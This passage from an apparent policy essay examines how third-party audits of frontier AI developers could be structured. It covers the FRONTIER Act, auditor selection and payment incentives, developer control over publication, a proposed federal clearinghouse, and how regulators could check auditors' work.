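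The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give auditors the harder task of judging whether each very large developer's framework, if properly followed, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk, writes King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill. An under secretary would license these private "independent verification organizations" and oversee their work, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan lead the bill's sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee.

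The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. However, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers in areas including audits. If Congress passed it in this form, the Illinois audits might never begin.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators without a law requiring it. Charnock and colleagues report that the heads of xAI and Microsoft have signalled general support for the idea. But Brundage and colleagues pointed out in January that standards for working with outside assessors were still early, and that developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any review that used non-public information.

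There may not be enough auditors for all this work. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, accept that most frontier safety expertise is inside the companies. They think organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio already have much of what is needed, and that a legal requirement would attract more people to the field. (Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this kind of private verification.) Charnock and colleagues are less sure about the near term, because few organisations can do embedded assessments and those that can may have to take staff away from testing models before release.

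### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose each of five qualified auditors has a 20% chance of approving a particular flawed estimate, and their judgements are independent. If the developer can ask each for a preliminary view before choosing, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one who would approve. If someone else picks the auditor at random, the chance of approval is 20%.

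Payment creates a similar problem, even when the fee does not depend on the result, because an auditor may hope for more work from the same client. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15% of an auditor's fees may threaten the auditor's independence. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers would get an average of 20% of its fees from each. Many AI experts also own shares in these companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but let others on the team do so if they disclose it. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors.

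The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would still pay for audits but could no longer reward an auditor for a favourable report by hiring it again.

Some experimental evidence supports this approach. Stein and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Duflo and others on a field experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. The experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment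 changed several things at once, it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Repeating a measurement of chimney smoke is also much easier than checking the probability of a catastrophe.

Paying into the clearinghouse would be voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide might stay out. Random assignment also works best when auditors are interchangeable, but a team that is excellent at cybersecurity may be poor at judging biological risk. The clearinghouse would need to choose among auditors with the right expertise, and for some risks there might be only one or two.

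### What gets published

Developers have had very different amounts of control over what reviewers publish.

| Review or proposal | The developer's control |
|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's automated-research estimate | Could redact text or veto publication; did neither |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | Could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies | No approval needed, but readers cannot see where some context is missing |
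| Illinois audits from 2028 | Must publish a redacted report |
| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Narrow redactions only; no veto |

The third row refers to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information. METR had more editorial independence in that project than in earlier ones, which may mean developers are becoming more willing to give up control.

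A veto over publication can persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it distorts what the public learns. If a developer commissioned ten reviews and blocked the three worst, readers would see seven favourable ones and might conclude that there were no serious problems. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR state publicly that a review was under way. If the review had then not been published, people would have had good reason to suspect that its findings were unfavourable. Registering every audit when it begins would have the same effect for all developers.

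If some material has to stay secret, a regulator could receive the full report while the public gets a redacted one, as long as someone at the regulator can understand the full version.

### Who checks the auditors

Governments still need their own expertise when they rely on private auditors, because someone has to notice when an auditor does poor work. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, argue that only a government can legitimately license these organisations and revoke their licences. A regulator that cannot judge an auditor's report any better than it could judge the developer's would have trouble using that power.

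The usual reply is that overseeing auditors takes fewer people than auditing. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies employ fewer staff when they oversee private auditors, and can rely more on generalists. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government approval of its standards and the power to withdraw accreditation.

Using private auditors could greatly reduce the number of reviewers a regulator needs. In the hypothetical workload of 40 major models a year, re-estimating every model's risk took 40 full-time reviewers. If private auditors did that work, the regulator could spend one person-week reading each report and repeat four randomly chosen audits in full. This would take 200 person-weeks, or five reviewers. An auditor responsible for ten of the 40 audits would have about a 70% chance of having at least one repeated. If the auditor could lose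 its licence for careless work, that chance might be enough to keep it careful.

The five reviewers would have to be very good specialists, though, because a generalist can check whether an auditor disclosed its other clients but not whether it stopped a test too early. A regulator could pay each of five specialists far more than it could pay each of 40. It would also need its own access to the models, which AISI, for example, has no legal right to demand. Repeating some audits would help the reviewers keep practical skills that they would lose by only reading reports.
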